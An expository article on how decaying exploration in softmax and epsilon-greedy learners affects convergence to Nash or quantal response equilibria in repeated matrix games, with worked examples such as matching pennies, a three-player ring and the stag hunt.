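# Decaying exploration and convergence to Nash equilibrium in repeated games

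## Games, exploration rules and what it means for play to converge

Game theory studies situations in which what one person gets depends on what others choose. Its best-known solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. The definition does not specify how players would reach an equilibrium, and since the 1950s game theorists have tried to explain this through learning. In their models, the same players repeat a game and adjust to what they have seen. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards, now run the same kind of process on a much larger scale.

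Most such learners have to try actions that look worse, because a player who never tries an action cannot learn its payoff. They commonly explore often at first and less over time. There are proofs that this works for a single learner in a fixed environment. When several learners play the same game, whether play converges depends on the game, the learning rule, how fast exploration fades, and which of several meanings a writer gives to "converge".

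### Matching pennies

In a matrix game all players choose once, at the same time, from finite lists of actions, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination. In a repeated matrix game the same players face the same table round after round. Matching pennies is the smallest interesting case. Two players each show a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the opposite. (The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell.)

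| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. The matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q. The matcher's expected payoff is 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the other player does. The matcher's best response is heads when q is above ½ and tails when q is below ½, and the matcher is indifferent when q is exactly ½. The mismatcher's best response is tails when p is above ½ and heads when p is below ½, and the mismatcher is indifferent when p is exactly ½.

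Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, checks the four ways of playing without mixing. Starting from heads–heads, the mismatcher wants to switch to tails, then the matcher to tails, then the mismatcher back to heads, and then the matcher back to heads, which returns the players to where they began. The game's only Nash equilibrium is p = q = ½, where each player chooses heads half the time and neither wants to change. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

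Learners seldom reach an exact equilibrium, so theorists also use the looser notion of a δ-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than δ by changing only its own strategy. If the matcher shows heads 60% of the time and the mismatcher plays 50–50, the mismatcher could gain 0.2 by always showing tails, so this is a 0.2-Nash equilibrium. If both always show heads, the mismatcher could gain 2 by switching to tails. Garrido-Merchán warns that in some games a profile with a small δ lies far from every exact equilibrium.

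### Why a learner explores, and three rules for doing it

Exploration is easiest to see with a single player. In the bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, treat it as the most basic case of choosing between the option that has paid best so far (exploitation) and others that might pay more (exploration).

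Pure exploitation can leave a player stuck on the worse option forever. Suppose machine A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.6. A gambler tries each once and from then on plays whichever has the better average. With probability 0.2, A pays on its first try and B does not. B's average then stays at zero while A's stays above zero, so the gambler never returns to B. Researchers score bandit rules by their regret, the payoff lost by not playing the best machine every time. While stuck on A, the gambler's regret grows by 0.1 a round. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) analyze regret round by round in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*.

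The exploration rules that matter for games all use an estimate Q(a) of the payoff from each of the k available actions. An epsilon-greedy player takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the k actions uniformly at random, where ε is the exploration rate. The random pick can also be the action with the highest estimate, so that action has total probability 1 − ε + ε/k and every other action has probability ε/k.

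The softmax rule, which some papers call Boltzmann or logit choice, uses the sizes of the estimates:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

The lower the temperature τ, the more strongly the player favors better actions. If the mismatcher shows heads 70% of the time, heads is worth 0.4 to the matcher and tails is worth −0.4. A matcher with those estimates plays heads with probability 0.69 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.2. An epsilon-greedy matcher would play heads with the same probability whether the estimated value of heads exceeded that of tails by 0.001 or by 0.8.

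At low temperatures softmax barely explores at all. With estimates of 1 and −1 and τ = 0.1, the worse action has a probability of about two in a billion. Some algorithms therefore mix softmax with uniform play:

$$p(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}$$

Setting ε = 0.02 lifts the neglected action to at least one round in a hundred.

The estimates themselves come from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, reduces in a one-state game to

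$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + \alpha\, r$$

for the action a just played, where r is the payoff it brought and α, the step size, lies between 0 and 1. The other estimates stay as they were. (The full rule adds a term for the value of the next state. A matrix game has only one state, so a player who cares only about the current round can drop it.) The player sees its own action and its own payoff and nothing else, a condition known as payoff-based learning or bandit feedback. If α = 1/n at the n-th trial of an action, the estimate is the plain average of everything that action has paid. A constant α gives recent payoffs more weight. Step size and exploration rate are separate dials, and an algorithm may turn down one and leave the other alone.

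### How fast exploration may fade

In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) give two conditions for a decaying exploration rule used by a single learner. The learner must try every action infinitely often (in games with states, in every state that it keeps revisiting), and in the limit it must choose the action with the highest estimated value. They call a rule that meets both conditions "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. Exploration must therefore fall to zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops trying any action.

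Exploration decays slowly enough for an action to be tried infinitely often if the sum of the probabilities of choosing it, taken over all rounds, grows without limit. With an exploration rate of 1/t in round t, the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, although it reaches only about 14.4 after a million rounds. With a rate of 1/t², the sum never exceeds 1.65.

In a game with two actions, half of the random draws land on each. On average, the 1/t schedule produces about seven random trials of a given action in the first million rounds and about a third of a trial in the second million, and it keeps producing them forever. The 1/t² schedule produces less than one such trial in total. After round 100, the player has about a 1% chance of ever making another random draw, so a player on this schedule can repeat the gambler's mistake. Singh and colleagues prove that ε = c/n is GLIE when c lies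 between 0 and 1 and n counts visits to the state. Schedules that fade more slowly, such as 1/√t, are also GLIE.

For softmax, the test limits how fast the temperature can fall. Singh and colleagues show that it may fall like C/ln n, where C is the largest gap between the current estimates. In matching pennies, payoffs run from −1 to 1, so C is at most 2 and τ = 2/ln t passes the test. Under this schedule, the temperature is still 0.145 after a million rounds, and an action whose estimate trails by 0.1 is still chosen a third of the time.

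If a Q-learner uses a GLIE rule, its payoffs have finite variance, and its step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, then its estimates provably converge to the true values and its behavior to the optimal policy. Singh and colleagues also note that a learner whose exploration fades adapts more and more slowly to change, whereas one that explores forever stays adaptable but never becomes fully optimal.

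### Why the guarantee fails in a game

This drawback is harmless in the theorem's own setting, where each action's payoff comes from a fixed distribution. In a game, that distribution depends on the actions of the other players, who are also learning. In *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) explain that classical reinforcement learning runs into trouble with several agents because it assumes a stationary environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that a player can treat its opponents as part of a fixed environment if they have stopped learning, but not if everyone is adjusting at once.

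For example, suppose the mismatcher shows heads 70% of the time for the first thousand rounds, and the matcher, who averages all past payoffs and explores at rate 1/t, has played heads nearly every time. The matcher's estimates are near 0.4 for heads and, say, −0.4 for tails. If the mismatcher then drops to 30%, heads is worth −0.4, but the matcher's estimate for heads takes another thousand rounds of playing heads to fall to zero. It never falls all the way to −0.4, so it stays above the estimate for tails, which only a random trial of tails can correct. The matcher can expect one such trial between round 1,000 and round 7,400.

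By then the mismatcher may well have changed its play again. The schedule that gives a lone learner its guarantee leaves this one with accurate estimates of how its opponent used to play. A larger step size would help it forget old play, but its estimates would keep fluctuating. Each player's exploration also changes the payoffs from which the other is learning.

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumption about the payoffs, so its results apply even when an opponent generates them. The results bound regret, here the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, but low regret for every player is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two rock-paper-scissors players who always happen to make the same choice, each of the three a third of the time. Both average zero and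 no fixed action would have done better, so neither has any regret. But a player about to show rock who knew the pattern could win by switching to paper, so the pattern is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Three things that can converge

A claim that a learning rule "converges" may refer to the value estimates, the average of past play, or the players' current strategies. In matching pennies, some of these can converge while others do not.

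Value estimates can settle without fixing anyone's behavior. At the equilibrium both coins are worth zero, so correct estimates don't tell the player to mix half and half. The same holds in any mixed equilibrium, because all the actions a player uses there must have the same expected payoff. Unless the two estimates tie exactly, an epsilon-greedy player shows one coin with probability 1 − ε/2, which goes to 1 as exploration fades, so its current strategy cannot approach 50–50. Garrido-Merchán expects a greedy learner in this game to run around the four-step cycle for as long as it trains. A softmax player can produce any mix it needs if the gap between its estimates shrinks in proportion to the temperature.

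The time average of play can converge to equilibrium even if play itself never settles. If the players go around the four-step cycle, one step per round, each shows heads in half of all rounds and each of the four outcomes comes up a quarter of the time, as equilibrium play would give on average. In every round, though, one player is losing for certain and would gain 2 by switching.

Fictitious play, the oldest learning rule in the field, behaves much like this. Each player assumes that the opponent draws from a fixed distribution, estimates it from the frequencies of past actions, and best-responds. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies for 20,000 rounds. Both players chose heads with frequency 0.5025, but they kept switching between heads and tails in longer and longer runs. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where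 one player's gain is the other's loss. When theorists write that fictitious play converges, they mean that the players' beliefs about each other converge, as Ozdaglar and colleagues define it.

Each player's average play can also match the equilibrium when the result is lopsided. If both players alternate between heads and tails, always showing the same side, each plays heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but the matcher wins every round.

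Last-iterate convergence, the strictest of the three, means that the strategies in use approach equilibrium. The actions themselves can stay random. Two players at the equilibrium of matching pennies still show heads and tails unpredictably, with fixed 50–50 odds. A rule's time average can converge while the strategies in use move away from equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán simulated multiplicative weights, which applies softmax to the actions' running payoff totals, in rock-paper-scissors from a starting point close to the equilibrium. Over 2,000 rounds, a standard measure of distance from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.2, even though the time average still converges.

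In a balanced zero-sum game, both players earn about zero on average whether their strategies have settled or are cycling, so an observer cannot distinguish the two cases from payoff records. The observer has to calculate how much a player could gain by best-responding to the opponent's current strategy, which is the δ in the definition above.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Softmax players at a fixed temperature cannot rest at a Nash equilibrium in general, because they always leave some probability on inferior actions. They have a resting point of their own. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced it as a statistical model of human choice, in which players respond to relative payoffs with some error and assume that others do the same, and they fitted it to data from experiments. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, every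 player's strategy is the softmax response, at temperature τ, to the strategies of the others:

$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{u_i(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u_i(b)/\tau}}$$

Here u(a) is the payoff a player expects from action a when the others play their equilibrium strategies. The formula is the softmax rule with true values in place of estimates, and it must hold for all players at once. In the QRE of matching pennies, both players choose each action with probability 1/2 at every temperature.

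How far is a QRE from a Nash equilibrium? Take logarithms of the formula for one player. Every action then satisfies

$$u(a) = \tau \ln p(a) + c$$

with the same constant c. The best action is therefore the one the player uses most, and it pays τ ln p_max + c, where p_max is the probability of that action. The player's average payoff is c − τH, where H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) is the entropy of the strategy, a measure of spread that runs from 0 for a single action to ln k for a uniform mix of k actions. Subtracting gives the most the player could gain by deviating:

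$$\text{gain} = \tau\,(H + \ln p_{\max})$$

Since H is at most ln k, where k is the largest number of actions any player has, and ln p_max is never positive, the gain is at most τ ln k. A QRE at temperature τ is thus a δ-Nash equilibrium with δ no larger than τ ln k. At τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.069 with two actions and only 0.69 with a thousand.

The bound is an old result. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses it to choose τ, since any τ no higher than δ/ln k guarantees a given δ. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) replaces the bound with the exact gap, which can be much smaller. In matching pennies, H is ln 2 and ln p_max is −ln 2, so these cancel and the exact gap is zero.

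Equivalently, a QRE is an exact Nash equilibrium of an altered game, in which each player receives its ordinary payoff plus a bonus of τH for spreading its choices. The bonus is at most τ ln k, so a player at a QRE can raise its ordinary payoff by at most τ ln k by changing its strategy. For a learner that is close to a QRE but not at one, *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) adds a second term to the bound. This term depends on how strong an incentive the altered payoffs still give the player to change its strategy, and it is zero at the QRE. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) also uses the distance from QRE as an intermediate step in bounding the distance from Nash equilibrium.

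In an asymmetric version of matching pennies, the resting points move as the temperature changes. The first player gets 2 if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second and −1 otherwise, and the second player gets the negative of that payoff. In the only Nash equilibrium, both play their first action with probability 0.4. Garrido-Merchán solved for the QRE at a series of temperatures, and the gains from deviating follow from the exact formula.

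| Temperature τ | First player, first action | Second player, first action | Largest gain from deviating | Bound τ ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

As τ goes to zero, so does the bound. Because payoffs vary continuously with strategies, any profile that a sequence of QRE approaches must be an exact Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is such a limit. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the limits form a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in almost all games the logit version singles out one of them. Suppose the first player chooses a or b, the second chooses c or d, and both get a payoff of 1 unless they play (a, d), which gives both 0. The pair (a, c) is a Nash equilibrium. But in any QRE the second player chooses d with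 positive probability, so b has a higher expected payoff than a and the first player chooses b more than half the time, which means no sequence of QRE can converge to (a, c).

These results locate the resting points of softmax players and show that those points move toward Nash equilibria as the temperature falls. Whether players reach these points and follow them as they move depends on the learning dynamics, which the definition of QRE does not specify. Even in matching pennies, where the resting point is the same at every temperature, learners may spiral into it, circle it, or get stuck on one side of the coin because the temperature fell too soon.

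## Softmax learning in matrix games at high and low temperature

To find out where softmax players end up when they learn from one another, researchers replace the round-by-round updates with a differential equation. They use this equation to determine whether play that starts near a QRE returns to it and what happens when the temperature falls.

### The softmax Q-learning equation

Suppose a player updates its estimates in small steps, so that strategies barely change from one round to the next. The estimate for action a then moves at the rate

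$$\dot Q(a) = \alpha\,\big(u(a) - Q(a)\big)$$

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a against the others' current strategies. By the softmax rule, ln p(a) equals Q(a)/τ minus a term that is the same for all actions, so the growth rate of p(a) is

$$\frac{\dot p(a)}{p(a)} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\dot Q(a) - \sum_b p(b)\,\dot Q(b)\Big) = \frac{\alpha}{\tau}\Big(u(a) - \bar u - \big(Q(a) - \bar Q\big)\Big)$$

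Bars mark averages weighted by p. The softmax rule also implies that Q(a) − Q̄ = τ(ln p(a) + H), where H is the entropy of the strategy. Substituting this, and counting time in units of τ/α rounds, gives

$$\frac{\dot p(a)}{p(a)} = u(a) - \bar u - \tau\,\big(\ln p(a) + H\big)$$

Without the last term, this is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model how traits spread in a population. An action gains probability if its payoff is above the player's current average. The entropy term works against this by raising the probability of rare actions and lowering that of common ones. If a player uses two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then at τ = 0.1 the term adds 0.20 to the growth rate of the rare action and subtracts 0.02 from that of the common one. The probabilities stay constant only if the common action's payoff is 0.22 higher.

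At a rest point where every action has positive probability, the right-hand side is zero for all actions, so u(a) − τ ln p(a) has the same value for every action, which is the QRE condition. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, state that in any finite game where all temperatures are positive, interior rest points exist and are exactly the QRE.

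The derivation assumes that the player updates all its estimates at the same speed. A real Q-learner updates its estimate for an action only when it plays that action, so its estimates for rarely played actions lag. Kianercy and Galstyan (2012), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, point out that dividing each update by the action's frequency removes this lag. Near a uniform profile, updating only the played action affects only the speed of learning, since every action is played about equally often.

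With two actions, one number describes a strategy. Let ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of the first action, which is zero at 50–50, and let g be the payoff of the first action minus that of the second. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for the other leaves

$$\dot \ell = g - \tau \ell$$

### Two players who want to match

Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The game has three Nash equilibria: both play the first action, both play the second, or both mix 50–50.

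Suppose one player chooses the first action with probability p and the other with probability q. The payoff gap between the first and second actions for the player using p is g = 2q − 1, so a QRE needs ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2q − 1)/τ, and the same equation with p and q exchanged. Each player's response rises with the other's probability, so p = q. If p were larger than q, the player facing p would use the first action more than the player facing q, which would make q larger than p. The uniform profile, p = q = 1/2, solves the equation at every temperature.

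The stability of the uniform profile depends on how strongly the players react to a small deviation from it. If one player moves from 50% to 51%, the other's payoff gap becomes 0.02 and its softmax response moves by 0.5/τ percentage points. At τ = 1 the response is half a point, so the deviation dies out as the players react to each other. At τ = 0.4 it is 1.25 points, so the deviation grows. The threshold is τ = 1/2, above which the uniform profile is the only QRE and below which there are two more, both stable.

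| Temperature τ | Probability of the favored action at a stable QRE | Most a player could gain by deviating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.763 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.855 | 0.103 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

At temperatures above 1/2, the players therefore settle at an exact Nash equilibrium, the one that pays each of them 0.5. As the temperature falls below 1/2, they leave it, pass through profiles that are worse approximations to Nash equilibrium, and then approach one of the two equilibria that pay 1. The equations are symmetric, so which of the two they reach depends on chance.

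### Three players who each want to differ from the one before

In a three-player ring game, each player chooses heads or tails and earns 1 if its choice differs from that of the player before it, and 0 otherwise. If the first player favors heads in equilibrium, the second must play tails, the third must play heads, and the first must then play tails, which is a contradiction, and likewise for tails. The uniform profile, in which every player mixes 50–50, is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only QRE at any temperature. Each player's probability of heads decreases in the previous player's, so composing the three responses gives a decreasing function, which has at most one fixed point.

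If the player before chooses heads with probability q, the payoff gap is 1 − 2q. Close to 50–50, q − ½ is about a quarter of that player's log-odds, so

$$\dot \ell_k = -\tfrac12\,\ell_{k-1} - \tau\,\ell_k$$

This system has the eigenvalues

$$-\tau - \tfrac12 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tau + \tfrac14 \pm \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\,i$$

A deviation dies out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which requires τ > 1/4. Below 1/4, a small deviation spirals outward. If one player leans toward heads, the next leans toward tails and the third toward heads, which pushes the first toward tails. Because estimates lag behind play, each player responds to a lean that its neighbor has already begun to give up.

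Just below the threshold, one lap of the spiral takes about 3.6/α rounds, or 360 rounds with a step size of 0.01. As τ approaches zero, a lap takes about 290 rounds with the same step size, and each player spends nearly all of that time close to pure heads or pure tails. Three players in a ring cannot all differ from their predecessors, so when all three are close to pure strategies, at least one matches its predecessor and could gain nearly 1 by switching. Lowering the temperature below the threshold therefore changes play from an exact Nash equilibrium to permanent cycling, even though the QRE stays the same.

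The three players earn close to 2 between them on the low-temperature cycle, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) simulates a family of games that includes this one. Play cycled around the equilibrium at low temperatures and converged at high ones, and the total payoff fell as the temperature rose. Total payoff also fell with temperature, on average, in 35 random games with five players and five actions each.

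### Two players with two actions each

The ring needs three players because two softmax players with two actions each cannot cycle forever at positive temperature, as Kianercy and Galstyan prove. On a plane with the two players' log-odds as axes, the learning equation shrinks every area at the rate τ₁ + τ₂, the sum of the players' temperatures. The region inside a closed loop would keep its area, so there are no loops and play always converges to a rest point. Volumes also shrink in the three-player game, but a closed curve in three dimensions encloses no volume, so the argument does not rule out a cycle. At zero temperature areas do not shrink, and players of matching pennies circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

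The first player's payoff gap is Ay + B, where y is the probability that the second player uses its first action. The second player's gap is Cx + D, where x is the probability that the first player uses its first action. If A and C have opposite signs, one player wants to match and the other to differ, as in matching pennies. The game then has a single QRE, and play converges to it from any mixed starting point at any positive temperatures.

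If A and C have the same sign, there can be up to three QRE, but having more than one requires AC to be at least 16τ₁τ₂. In the matching game A = C = 2, so when both players use the same temperature τ, the threshold is again τ = 1/2. Games with three Nash equilibria have three QRE at low temperature. Two are stable and close to the pure equilibria. The third is unstable and close to the mixed equilibrium, so softmax players who gradually lower their temperature will not converge to it.

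If both players have the same temperature, a game with one Nash equilibrium has one QRE at any temperature. Unequal temperatures can add QRE that correspond to no Nash equilibrium. Suppose the first player's gap is y + 0.1, so its first action always pays more, and the second player's gap is proportional to x − 0.8, so it prefers its first action only when x exceeds 0.8. In the only Nash equilibrium, both play their first actions. But if the second player is nearly greedy and the first has a temperature between about 0.07 and 0.79, there is also a stable QRE where the second player almost always plays its second action. The first player's first action then pays only slightly more than its second, so it plays the first less than 80% of the time, and the second player does better with its second action. This extra QRE disappears once the first player's temperature drops below about 0.07, but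 lowering only the second player's temperature would not remove it.

### Games in which every positive temperature works

Leonardos and colleagues extend the result for matching pennies to networks of any size. Each player plays a two-player game with each of its neighbors, using the same strategy against all of them, and some positively weighted sum of the players' payoffs is always zero. Such a game has a single QRE for any positive temperatures, and play converges to it from any interior starting point.

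The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, from the QRE to the current strategies. Its rate of change contains payoff terms and entropy terms. The payoff terms cancel because one player's gain is another's loss, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_k w_k\,D(p_k \,\|\, x_k) = -\sum_k w_k\,\tau_k\,\big[D(p_k \,\|\, x_k) + D(x_k \,\|\, p_k)\big]$$

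where p is the QRE, x the current profile and w the weights. The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the QRE, so the distance falls exponentially. At zero temperature it would stay constant, which is the circling in matching pennies.

The cancellation does not occur in the ring of three, because no player's payoff depends on whether the next player succeeds. If each player also earned 1 for matching the player after it, one player in each neighboring pair would win exactly when the other lost, and the cancellation would occur. The last two eigenvalues would become −τ ± (√3/2)i, and play would converge at every positive temperature.

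In the equation's own time the distance shrinks at a rate of at least τ, which seems to make cold players slow. But one unit of that time lasts τ/α rounds, so if all players share the same τ and α, the distance shrinks at a rate of at least α per round at any temperature. The difficulty at low temperature lies in the approximation by a differential equation. If two players of ordinary matching pennies update both estimates with exact expected payoffs once a round, their spiral contracts only if

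$$\alpha < \frac{2\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}$$

With α = 0.1 this fails below τ = 0.23, and with α = 0.01 it fails below 0.07. The theorem holds for any positive temperature only in the limit of small steps, so players who lower the temperature must also shrink their step size, roughly in proportion to the square of the temperature.

Potential games are the other well-behaved class. In these games, a single function Φ measures every player's gain from changing strategy. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that softmax learning increases Φ plus the sum of the players' entropies, each weighted by a temperature. Play therefore always approaches the set of QRE. There may be several QRE, as in the matching game, which is a potential game.

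### How much exploration is enough in other games

The ring converges at high temperature, and so does every other game. Hussain and colleagues prove that play converges to a unique QRE if every player's temperature satisfies

$$\tau > D\,(N-1)$$

where N is the number of players and D is the most that one opponent can change the payoff of any of a player's actions by switching its own. A strong enough entropy term makes the game monotone, which means roughly that when players shift their strategies, the actions they shift toward do not on the whole become more profitable. If a game is monotone to begin with, as zero-sum networks are, any positive temperature will do.

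The factor N − 1 asks for more exploration with every added player, even if most players never meet. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, replace it for networks in which every link carries the same two-player game. Their condition is

$$\tau > I\,\rho$$

Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network, lies between the average and the largest number of neighbors a player has. It equals 2 for a ring of any length. I measures how far the interests of two linked players coincide, and it is zero if their payoffs are exactly opposed. (For payoff matrices A and B it is the spectral norm of A plus the transpose of B.)

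Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, starts from the softmax function itself. Earlier proofs had assumed that a change in payoffs can move the softmax probabilities by up to its own size. The true maximum is half of that, so the certified temperature halves as well:

$$\tau > \tfrac12\,\lVert W \rVert$$

W is the matrix that turns the players' strategies into payoffs, with the parts that cannot affect a softmax choice removed, such as a bonus added equally to all actions. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The condition applies whenever payoffs are linear in the others' strategies, as in all two-player and network games. Wang proves convergence for a related process in which strategies move directly toward the softmax response. The same bound, applied to the estimates instead of the strategies, also covers the Q-learning equation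 when all players share one step size.

The worked examples show how cautious these conditions are.

| | Matching game | Ring of three |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform profile loses stability below | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Hussain and colleagues guarantee convergence above | 1 | 2 |
| Leonte and colleagues guarantee convergence above | 2 | 2 |
| Wang guarantees convergence above | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Wang's condition is exact for the matching game, so no general condition of this form could have a smaller constant. But its threshold for the ring is twice the true value, because the norm does not reflect that reactions there oppose the original lean.

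Leonte and colleagues also treat random networks, in which any two players are linked with probability π. With high probability, ρ is at most (N − 1)π, the expected number of neighbors, plus terms that grow more slowly. Their theorems for random networks leave out the factor I. For one of their games, with 150 players, π = 0.05 and I = 0.2, the full condition requires a temperature above about 5.3 at 99% confidence. But when they simulated that game with the discrete algorithm for 4,000 rounds, more than 150 players converged at temperatures below 2. With π = 0.75, as few as 25 players could fail to converge. Convergence therefore depends less on the number of players than on how many others each one plays against.

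All these temperatures are high compared with the payoffs. At τ = 2, a player in the ring who was certain to win with one coin would still choose the other 38% of the time. The theorems guarantee convergence to a QRE, which can be far from any Nash equilibrium at such temperatures.

### Cooling selects among equilibria

One response is to start at a high temperature, where play converges, and lower it slowly enough that play keeps tracking the QRE. At very high temperatures, the only QRE is close to uniform. As τ falls, this QRE traces a curve called the principal branch. McKelvey and Palfrey found that in almost all games this curve leads to a single Nash equilibrium as τ goes to zero.

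In games with two players and two actions each, that end point is the risk-dominant equilibrium if the QRE satisfy a monotonicity condition, according to the working-paper version of Turocy (2005), *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is the one that has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who plays each action with equal probability. The published article shows how to follow these curves numerically, and Gambit, a software package for game theory, uses the method to compute equilibria.

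A program can follow a branch whether or not it is stable. In the ring of three, the branch stays at the uniform profile, so tracing it gives the Nash equilibrium immediately, but players who learn as the temperature falls leave the branch at τ = 1/4. In the matching game, the branch also stays uniform and leads to the mixed equilibrium, but learners leave the branch at τ = 1/2.

Leonardos and colleagues use cooling to select an equilibrium in zero-sum networks, which can have infinitely many. They simulated a chain of seven players who each want to match the next player and differ from the previous one. In 100 runs without exploration, the odd-numbered players always ended on the same action, but the even-numbered ones ended on a different mixture each time. When all seven explored, every run reached the same QRE. When only the first three explored, the final mixtures of players 4 and 6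 still varied. The paper proposes lowering the temperatures much more slowly than the players learn, so that play stays near the current QRE. It proves that learning converges to the QRE at fixed temperatures and argues from this that the whole process approximates a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't specify how slow the cooling must be.

A change in temperature shifts the log-odds even if the value estimates stay the same. The learning equation suggests that this shift is small if the temperature's percentage fall per round is small compared with α. Under the schedule τ = 2/ln t, which passed the single-learner test, the temperature falls by about 0.015% in round 1,000, while the estimates' weight on past payoffs falls by 1% if α = 0.01.

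### Heating and cooling again

Raising the exploration rate and then lowering it can leave players at a different equilibrium from the one where they started. Leonardos and Piliouras show this with a stag hunt. Two players who both hunt stag get 3 each. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other, who hunts hare, gets 2. If both hunt hare, they get 1.5 each. All-stag and all-hare are Nash equilibria. Stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other player hunts it with probability above 0.6, so hare is risk-dominant.

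No QRE with equal temperatures has a stag probability between 0.5 and 0.6, because stag pays less than hare in that range and a softmax player would choose it less than half the time. The QRE near all-stag are therefore not connected to the branch that starts at uniform play. Solving for a common temperature shows that the stag QRE exists only up to τ = 0.363, where players still hunt stag 82% of the time.

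If players who hunt stag at a low temperature explore at τ = 0.4 for long enough, they move to the only remaining QRE, where they hunt stag 3% of the time. When the temperature is lowered again, they follow the hare branch to all-hare and earn half of what they did before exploring. One player can cause this alone, since hare is the better choice against a partner who plays at random.

Exploration can also help. Leonardos and Piliouras ran the same cycle in a random two-player potential game with ten actions per player, starting from points near each of the 100 pairs of actions. Before exploration, the runs were at different local optima. At peak exploration all were near uniform play, and after cooling all reached the best optimum in the game. They also prove that for any factor M there are potential games in which a round of exploration multiplies every player's payoff by at least M, and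 others in which it divides it by at least M, for a range of starting points.

If the players prefer different equilibria, as in the "battle of the sexes", where both want to coordinate but disagree on which action, the outcome depends on the timing of both players' exploration. Leonardos and Piliouras kept one player's exploration schedule fixed and obtained two different outcomes by changing the other's. The final temperature alone therefore doesn't predict where play will end up.

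### A better approximation or a stable one

Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, put the conflict between closeness to Nash and stability into two inequalities. They study a single large population whose members choose among n actions. A score for each action absorbs payoffs at rate k and fades at rate a, and a softmax of the scores at temperature τ gives the strategy. Q-learning is the case a = k = α. The bound τ ln n on the gain from deviating at a rest point here becomes

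$$\frac{a\tau}{k}\,\ln n$$

and their proof guarantees that the rest point is stable if

$$\frac{a\tau}{k} > L$$

where L bounds how strongly strategies and payoffs feed back on each other. Lowering τ tightens the first inequality and can break the second. Adjusting a or k does not help, since both inequalities contain the same quantity.

In a population that plays the matching game, L is 1/2 and the second inequality gives the true threshold for stability. In general, the inequality is sufficient but not necessary. Zero-sum games, for example, stay stable at temperatures far below the threshold it gives, at least while the steps are small. In the ring of three, stability does conflict with keeping the gain small. With two actions, the bound on the gain falls below 0.1 only when τ is below 0.144, and at such temperatures play no longer settles.

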